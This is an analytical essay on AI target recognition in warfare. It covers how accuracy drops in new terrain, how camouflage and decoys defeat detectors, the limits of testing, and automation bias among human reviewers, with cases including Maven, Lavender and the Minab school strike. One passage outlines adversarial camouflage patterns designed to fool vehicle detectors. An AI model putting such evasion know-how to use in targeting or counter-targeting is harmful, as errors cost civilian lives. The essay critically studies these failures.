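The model's confidence may stay high even in unfamiliar conditions. In a common design, the software computes a raw score for each label on its list and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the list contains only "launcher", "truck" and "tank", and a farm trailer gets raw scores of 5, 2.5 and 1. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. That gives 91% for "launcher", 7% for "truck" and 2% for "tank". The trailer is none of these, but the formula always divides the full 100% among the listed labels. Engineers can adjust the scores so that labels with 90% confidence are right nine times in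 ten, but this holds only for images like those they used for the adjustment.

The best-known military example is a US Air Force trial that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using another sensor that looked almost straight down, and it was right about 25% of the time despite being 90% confident. Simpson blamed the training data.

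This measurement is weak because Simpson gave only a rough figure, and the report omits the number of images and the program's score before the change. But air forces routinely use new sensors and view targets from new angles, and nobody was even trying to fool the program.

### Jungle, snow and distance

Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses and, a year later, trees in Afghanistan as people. More than half of the early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book. The software improved, but it performed worse in unfamiliar places. Models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

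*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg story, reports that analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. It adds that Maven's training data was mostly from deserts. Air Force Times, also describing the Bloomberg story, reports that Maven's score fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Manson found that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow in particular, and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Neither account of the Bloomberg story gives the analysts' score in bad weather, which was probably also below 84%, so the gap between the analysts and Maven in those conditions is unknown.

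More recent tests of other models on other tasks show the same kind of fall, though they can't show how much Maven has improved since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general image model on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos shot in Ukraine. The model, which had no extra training for the task, had to sort the vehicles into types, such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right for 81% of the vehicles in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, so a commander who knew only the average would have expected the wrong score for every video. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the video.

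The model that performs best in a test may not perform best in unfamiliar conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of software for detecting landmines on the surface, found that the detectors ranked differently on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. It also found that larger models weren't consistently more robust.

Reports from Ukraine disagree about the range at which drones recognise a target. Early in 2025, CSIS put it at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions, up from 300 metres in earlier systems. But *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. The manufacturer was talking about first-person-view drones, which are small and flown by pilots through a video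 feed.

The distance at which a system can recognise a target depends heavily on its camera. A cheap camera might produce an image 1,280 pixels wide through a 90-degree lens. In that image, a tank 7 metres long covers about 15 pixels at 300 metres, 9 at 500 metres and between 4 and 5 at a kilometre. Nobody could tell a tank from a bus with 5 pixels. A narrower lens or a sharper sensor extends the range, but the lens shows less of the ground and the sensor costs more. Fog shortens the range of all these cameras.

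Range also matters less if the target is under a camouflage net. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. He thinks automatic targeting works for massive offensives, in which vehicles drive in the open.

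### Nets, paint and inflatable tanks

To measure the effect of camouflage, Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those kinds with and without camouflage. They scored it from 0 to 100 based on whether it named each vehicle correctly and how closely it drew a box around it. They then used an image generator to add artificial branches, nets and camouflage covers to the training photographs, and retrained the detector.

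| Test photographs | Trained without camouflage | Trained with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Nets | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The artificial images recovered somewhat less than half of the loss. They helped with foliage and nets, which the image generator could imitate well, but not with multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor and rarely appear in ordinary photographs. The small drop in the last row may be due to chance. The test was also easy in some respects, because most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which a person could plainly see a vehicle. The software had trouble telling one kind of vehicle from another, so these figures don't show how often a drone at 800 metres would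 miss the vehicle altogether.

Branches and nets can hide a vehicle from both people and software, but camouflage can also be designed specifically to fool software, by searching for the pattern that disrupts it most. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test in which a widely used detector scored 99.5% on clean pictures of vehicles and 38.2% once the vehicles had such a pattern. The pattern still worked when the researchers moved the vehicles into other backgrounds, including rainy and foggy ones. The test used edited pictures, however, and mud, distance and bad light would probably weaken the effect on a real truck. An army would also need the enemy's model, or a similar one, to design the pattern. It might recover one from a crashed drone, which is one reason Ukrainian companies encrypt their software.

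Decoys make the software detect targets that aren't there, whereas nets make it miss real ones. Russia uses cheap inflatable copies of aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in late November that the supply from China was growing. That month, Russian troops also began setting up false positions for air-defence teams along roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). The dummies are meant to distract drones that use machine vision, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

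To tell a good decoy from a tank, recognition software needs evidence beyond appearance, such as whether the object is warm, has left tracks in the mud or ever moves. More photographs of tanks won't solve this problem, since a good decoy looks like a tank. CSIS writes that recognition software picks up subtle differences that people miss, including those that expose decoys, but the same analysis lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. CSIS gives no figures for either claim. It is unclear how often decoys draw strikes.

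Other evidence can also be false, including an intercepted radio call that might persuade an analyst that a position is real. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk in January 2025 because the Russians were listening.

Software can also fail after it has found the right target. Stepanenko describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

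### How many alerts are right

A model with good recognition scores can still be wrong in most of its alerts in the field, because most things in a landscape aren't military. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles and the rest are things like cars, tractors and sheds. If the model finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects, it will flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 other objects. Only 9 of its 29 alerts, or 31%, will be right.

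If the weather changes so that the model finds 60% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises about 56 alerts, of which 6, or 11%, are right. The table adds two variations. In one, the enemy puts out 20 decoys, which the model flags as often as real military vehicles. In the other, half of the objects in the area are military.

| Invented case, 1,000 objects | Military vehicles present | Vehicles found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
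|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| Familiar conditions, 20 decoys | 10 | 9 | 37 | 19% |
| Unfamiliar conditions, half the objects military | 500 | 300 | 25 | 92% |

The last row matters for the argument over where autonomous weapons should be allowed, because a mediocre model over an armoured column in open desert may be right far more often than a good one over farmland. This supports the limits on area that the ICRC wants and Carey's idea of rating each cell of the map. It doesn't justify letting the drone attack everything in the desert, since the 25 false alerts could all be ambulances.

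The false-alert rate is also the figure that published tests most often leave out, and the comparison of 60% with 84% doesn't include one. Manson gives something close to it, reporting that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, the imaginary munition that searched 24 square kilometres for armoured vehicles would collect 240 false targets. A weapon with a short target list should do much better, because Maven searches for many kinds of object and passes its detections to analysts who can discard them. Engineers could also set the weapon to ignore any detection below, say, 95% confidence. That would reduce false alerts, but the weapon would miss more real vehicles, and the farm trailer shows that some false alerts come with high confidence.

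How much these errors matter to a force depends on whether it worries more about missing targets or hitting the wrong ones. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, argues that even a 25% error rate hardly matters when the weapons are cheap and numerous. This is right for missed targets. If each drone independently has a 75% chance of hitting the right target, the chance that two drones both fail is only about 6%. But sending more drones also increases the number of wrong hits, and the people living in the area suffer the consequences. On 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia. Analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen its target itself, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). It isn't known whether the software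 mistook the station for something else or was meant to target filling stations.

Long flights make such errors more likely because the drone passes over more objects and more kinds of terrain. In InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), the Ukrainian military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko prefers that an operator first bring the drone to the target area. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could threaten friendly troops or civilians.

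### What testing can establish

An engineer can check a simple machine by listing its parts and asking how each could fail. Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can do this fully for a vision model, because the range of possible images is practically unlimited. Testers have to run the model on a sample of images and infer how it will perform on others.

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 300 trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 100 trials. By the same rule, Arkin's machine would need about 3,000 engagements without a failure to show a rate below once in 1,000. If it failed once, it would need about 4,700 engagements in all.

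Running 3,000 trials on software is difficult because testers have to find enough images and know for certain what each one shows. The trials themselves are easy, since a computer can process 3,000 recorded images in minutes and testers don't need to fire anything. Stein and colleagues searched the internet for real photographs of seven kinds of camouflaged vehicle and found 303. For three of the seven, they found no photographs with multi-spectral covers. If a detector got all 303 right, that would only show that it fails less than about once in 100 times on close-ups taken from the ground.

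The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of the same tank in the same field are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A low average error rate can also hide a very high rate in one condition, as with the second Ukrainian video, so testers may want a separate guarantee for each condition. Five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain make 20 combinations, which would require 60,000 error-free trials at 3,000 per combination.

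A test result applies only if the enemy behaves as he did in the test. An enemy who learns that the model misses vehicles under hay will cover his vehicles with hay. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in testing then no longer predicts how often the model will fail, because the enemy is choosing the conditions that cause failures. Makers of self-driving cars have this problem much less, because pedestrians don't study the software to find ways to avoid detection.

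Testing can still show that a weapon is bad, sometimes after only a few trials. The Air Force program would have failed within a dozen images. Testing can also support a claim about how a weapon performs in a narrow range of conditions. A ship's gun faces few kinds of target and little scenery, so a few thousand trials cover a good part of what it will meet, but the same number covers very little of what a drone might meet over a province.

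Another approach is to use software on the weapon that compares incoming images with the training images and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The drone could then break off or ask for an operator. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines three such tools and argues for judging them by speed as well as accuracy. Speed is important for a drone because the alarm must come before the dive. The method suits unfamiliar surroundings, such as snow or jungle, better than decoys, because a picture of an inflatable tank in a familiar field may not differ enough from the training images to raise the alarm.

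### Retraining in the field

When a model starts to fail, people have to repair it. Someone gathers new images, usually from drones at the front, and someone else labels them. Engineers retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at what it did before, and the crews install the update. This work is upkeep, just as reloading the ship's gun is. A more autonomous weapon needs more of it because no pilot is there to notice that the snow is causing the software to make errors.

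Developing usable target-recognition algorithms can take a great deal of work. The Maven team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. When it tried to build one for hunting submarines, the recordings it needed didn't exist because the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The team eventually got such data, after some resistance from the navy.

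Published figures on how often Ukraine retrains its models are scarce. The clearest is for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, which needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon. Its engineers then update all the stations remotely. For cameras, CSIS reports only that recognition models need continuous updates with real battlefield data, and that Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies train models on the ministry's own data in a protected environment. The American programme that retrains some models nightly or weekly suggests that such frequent updates are technically possible, but they help only if there is new data to learn from.

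If the enemy changes camouflage every two weeks and an update takes one week, the model is out of date half the time. An army can shorten the delay with more labellers and engineers, or with artificial images like those from TNO, which can be made without waiting for drone photographs. But people still had to write the instructions for TNO's image generator, discard pictures in which it had removed or enlarged a gun barrel, and correct the bounding boxes. They also needed 14 real photographs to imitate multi-spectral covers properly.

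Unlike a gun without ammunition, a drone with an out-of-date model keeps working. It classifies objects as tanks with the same confidence as before and attacks them. If the engineers fall behind on updates or leave, the attacks may continue and become less accurate. A force that wants the need for updates to limit attacks would have to build in that limit, for example with software that blocks target selection once the last update is more than two weeks old.

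### People get it wrong too

Supporters of automation reply that software doesn't have to be perfect, because soldiers make mistakes too. A member of the Maven team who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The analysts in the Maven comparison missed or misnamed 16% of the objects. Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft, and in August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, though Maven was not involved.

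Decoys also fool people, and armies used them long before drones had software that could be fooled. In early December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a dummy weapon that Russian troops had left in plain view to attract drone operators' attention, while the real equipment nearby was much better hidden.

Software is better than people at some parts of the job. Just before one American strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice that a shepherd had walked into the picture. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. In another raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. Fatigue will also make an analyst miss things after six hours at a screen, but it doesn't affect software.

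The reply is therefore right that a machine's errors don't settle the matter by themselves. But Maven did 24 points worse than the analysts in the only direct comparison here, so the claim that a machine "can't be worse" is false on that evidence. That comparison is old, and a new one could well come out differently. A new test would have to give Maven and the analysts the same images, with the same weather and decoys, and count false alerts as well as missed targets.

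In both successes, the software quickly noticed a person in a large amount of video. It didn't have to determine who he was or whether anyone was allowed to attack him. This is an excellent reason to run the software alongside an analyst, where a detection can stop a strike, but a weaker reason to let it start a strike alone. Some errors also have nothing to do with recognition. A model could correctly label a building in Minab as a building, but that wouldn't help if the target list was years out of date.

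People and models also recover from mistakes differently. A pilot who wastes a drone on a mannequin can tell the rest of the unit that evening to watch whether the figures move. Every drone running the same software version will keep attacking mannequins until engineers retrain the model. The update can then correct all of those drones at once, whereas new pilots will have to learn the lesson again.

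## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Even a poor recognition program can be useful if a person checks each target it proposes and rejects the mannequins, tractors and borrowed buses. Many armed forces rely on this arrangement. But people sometimes approve targets they should reject, and how often depends on what they have to work with.

### What a useful review needs

An officer may have to approve or reject a strike on a truck on a supply road after software has labelled it as military and ranked it third on a list of targets.

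The officer needs time to look beyond the label, and information that didn't come through the same software, such as an intercepted call about the truck's cargo. The officer also needs to be able to interpret the evidence, to know where the program tends to fail, for instance in snow, and to be free to say no without damaging their career.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting when people lose control of AI, describes reviewers who move too fast, can't see the underlying data, or work in an institution that rewards speed over checking. Fixing one of these problems doesn't make up for another. An officer who has an hour to review a target but sees only the software's picture can't check that picture against the underlying data.

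An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, imagines how this might feel. At 02:47 an ally's AI model proposes a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Neither has met the analysts who built the file, and published Australian doctrine contains no procedure for the situation. The commander approves the strike, which goes well, but spends six months wondering about it. The article ends by reminding readers that they can say no.

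### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a label identifying a bus as a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

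A more accurate machine can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, because after 500 correct labels, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people missed more mistakes when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Experiments on following bad advice

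In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

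Participants were right 72.1% of the time before they heard from the robot. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

The researchers state that the task wasn't meant to model real military procedure. Participants had nothing to check once the symbol disappeared, and they didn't know that the robot was guessing. Their average confidence in their first answers was only 55%, so it wasn't foolish to defer to a partner who might have a better memory. The experiment is good evidence about reviewers who have no independent information, but weaker evidence about those who have some.

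People did have something to check in the next experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal publication 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

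People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a little more background and 16% among those with the most. The differences are modest, and these aren't error rates because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Still, they suggest that a short course on AI could make officers trust it more before it makes them better at judging its advice. People who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers slightly less often.

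There is less evidence from military personnel. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

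The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably inflated. The paper describes counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet its total for the cadets is 516. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, the design would produce about 524 trials, including those in which the AI agreed with the first answer. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which participants sensibly kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

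The cadets' lower error rate may come from their training, but the study can't establish that. On the practice task, where guessing gives 50%, the cadets scored 77% and the civilians 52%. The difference in error rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The test also took about 12 minutes, carried no danger, and measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how an officer performs ten hours into a shift or whether the officer notices when the machine fails to give a warning.

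### Patriot batteries and Aegis ships

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in which the automated tracking and identification systems made errors and the crews routinely defaulted to the automatic settings. The crews could have stopped the missiles, but they had seconds to decide and were used to trusting the machine.

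The navy organises its Aegis ships differently. *Army of None* (2018), by the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes how a ship's captain approves rules for what the system may engage on a particular mission. The crew can choose settings from manual to fully automatic, and can block all firing with a switch. Aegis can be as automatic as Patriot when a captain wants, but the crew has to decide how much to delegate and practises doing so.

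Scharre's comparison suggests that an organisation's habits matter as much as its software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also compares army and navy air-defence incidents and recommends changes to training, design and procedures.

Aegis crews have made serious mistakes too. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the cadet study, the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its identification under extreme stress. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected. So a reviewer can introduce an error as well as catch one. These incidents are too few, and conditions at sea and on land too different, to establish which service's practice is safer overall.

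### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

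Israel's military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description. According to The Cove, the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said such systems aid human analysis without replacing it, and dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also doubt that operators had only seconds. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they write that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

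If Abraham's sources are right, the review was nearly useless, and spending longer on the same check wouldn't have helped much. Confirming that a target is a man can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who isn't a fighter. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who didn't belong on it.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem starts with the commander who sets the required confidence level. A commander who sets it low accepts many mistakes in advance, and a reviewer who applies it carefully will approve them. To prevent this, the reviewer would need permission to reject targets that meet the required level.

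### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran. Newsweek reported in November that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested munitions and directions of attack.

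Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be true if officers turned most of those points into targets, but then there is little difference between suggesting a target and creating one.

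The public doesn't know how many people reviewed each target. If 20 reviewers worked continuously for 24 hours, they would have a combined 29 minutes or so for each of 1,000 targets, and one reviewer would have about 86 seconds per target.

A reviewer can open a recent satellite image and phone an analyst in half an hour. But keeping 20 seats filled around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts. With only 20 people, about seven would be on duty at once, and each target would get less than ten minutes. If the same lawyer or commander also had to approve every strike, that person would have 86 seconds for each one, no matter how many analysts had already looked at the target.

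Maven appeals partly because it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, units such as the 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the old cell's work was presumably moving data around, which software does better. Still, the smaller team has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

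Planners can check buildings and other fixed sites weeks before a war starts, so time pressure on the day of a strike doesn't excuse a poor review of them. Planners have no such lead time for a missile launcher that has just appeared on a road.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian officials put the toll above 175.

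The school, which had a website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Air Force Times reported that satellite images show a wall between them by 2016. Just Security concludes that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported in May that a US commander called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

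 The satellite images don't support that description, at least for the years since the wall went up.

Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Bloomberg gave a fuller account in September, which Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026) summarised as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying an American report of the same findings, added that images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts had noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

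Three CNN sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), say that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform had built-in alerts. This differs from the earlier account, in which people waited for the software to warn them. Both accounts may be true of different people or different files, but they call for different remedies.

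If nobody saw the analysts' note, giving reviewers more time with the same file would have helped little. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point about reviewers who had only the outdated information and would have had to compare old and new satellite images to spot the school. Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the file was current made an error of omission, which the cadet study couldn't measure. But if officials dismissed warnings, the information was available, and the command failed by valuing speed too highly.

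It's also unclear how much AI contributed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a program can pass on an error that people put into its database years earlier.

Palantir's spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

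The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this, but it hasn't published them. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, but lawmakers complained in July that Congress still hadn't received it (Egypt Independent, 2026). The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle which of the accounts described here is correct, because all of them are compatible with a person having approved the strike.

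### Who takes the blame

People also attack the wrong targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos's snipers saw movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

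Ramos had skilled people and several sources that appeared to agree, and was still wrong. We can't infer from one incident how often human judgment fails, and no armed force appears to have published comparable error rates for strikes with and without AI. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean.

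Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He judged his role fairly, since he had the authority to hold fire and knew the people advising him. A reviewer at a screen may have much less control over the result.

The anthropologist M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the last person in the chain, who takes the blame for a failure that person could hardly have prevented. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Taking the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving confused pilots to fly an aircraft that automation usually flew for them. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

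After Minab, blame could likewise fall on whoever approved the strike, since Palantir says the data wasn't its responsibility and Anthropic's chief executive says a human decides. That person may have had a file that looked current and no way to see the note from 2019. Elish's argument wouldn't apply to an officer who saw a warning and ignored it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell which happened. The Senate committee wants records of target selection, which would help investigators find out in future cases.

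Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their warning is a good reason to distrust a rule that requires only a signature, but not to abolish the signature, because removing a weak check doesn't make the target list more accurate.

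### What improves a review

Even an imperfect reviewer can prevent many mistakes. If a machine errs on 100 of 1,000 targets, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors wrongly approves 20 strikes, while one who catches 30% wrongly approves 70.

| Invented case, 1,000 targets | Machine's errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Hurried review | 100 | 30% | 70 |
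| Better machine, complacent reviewer | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Reviewer sees only the machine's data, which is wrong | 100 | 0% | 100 |

In the third row, engineers have halved the machine's errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and checks less, so more wrong targets get through than with the worse machine and a careful reviewer. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the reviewer relies on the same faulty database as the software.

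Experiments outside the military have found some ways to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or too demanding to follow, can increase misplaced trust. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them decide first or wait for the answer. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people liked them less.

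Asking analysts to decide before they see the software's answer isn't enough to ensure that they catch its mistakes. Holbrook's participants gave an answer before hearing from the robot, then changed most of the answers it disagreed with. They had no evidence to go back to. A targeting cell should therefore also give analysts evidence the software didn't supply, such as a new satellite image.

Telling reviewers how well engineers have tested a system may help too. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' response is encouraging, but the testing label was only a sentence on a screen and was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reassuring label on a bad system could make reviewers worse at catching its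 mistakes.

The Cove proposes five procedures for Australian units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag targets that depend on doubtful data or a recently updated model.
- A second person must approve the riskier strikes.
- The legal officer asks set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
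- The unit reviews strikes afterwards and records which model it used.

Nobody has shown that these checks work in combat, and some could become formalities. A second signature adds little if both people read the same file. The legal officer's question about independent evidence looks the most useful. If the reports about the Minab file are accurate, an honest "no" would have exposed its weakness. There is usually time to ask the question about a building that has stood in the same place for years.

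An army could also measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images of luggage. In exercises, a targeting cell could mix known false targets with real ones, at wartime speed and late in a shift, and count how many of each the reviewers reject. It would need both counts because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every real target.

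## Whether human control survives jamming, distance and speed

A reviewer who rejects a target still has to get that decision to the weapon. On a ship, the order travels a few metres along a cable, but over enemy territory it usually travels by radio, which the enemy is trying to jam.

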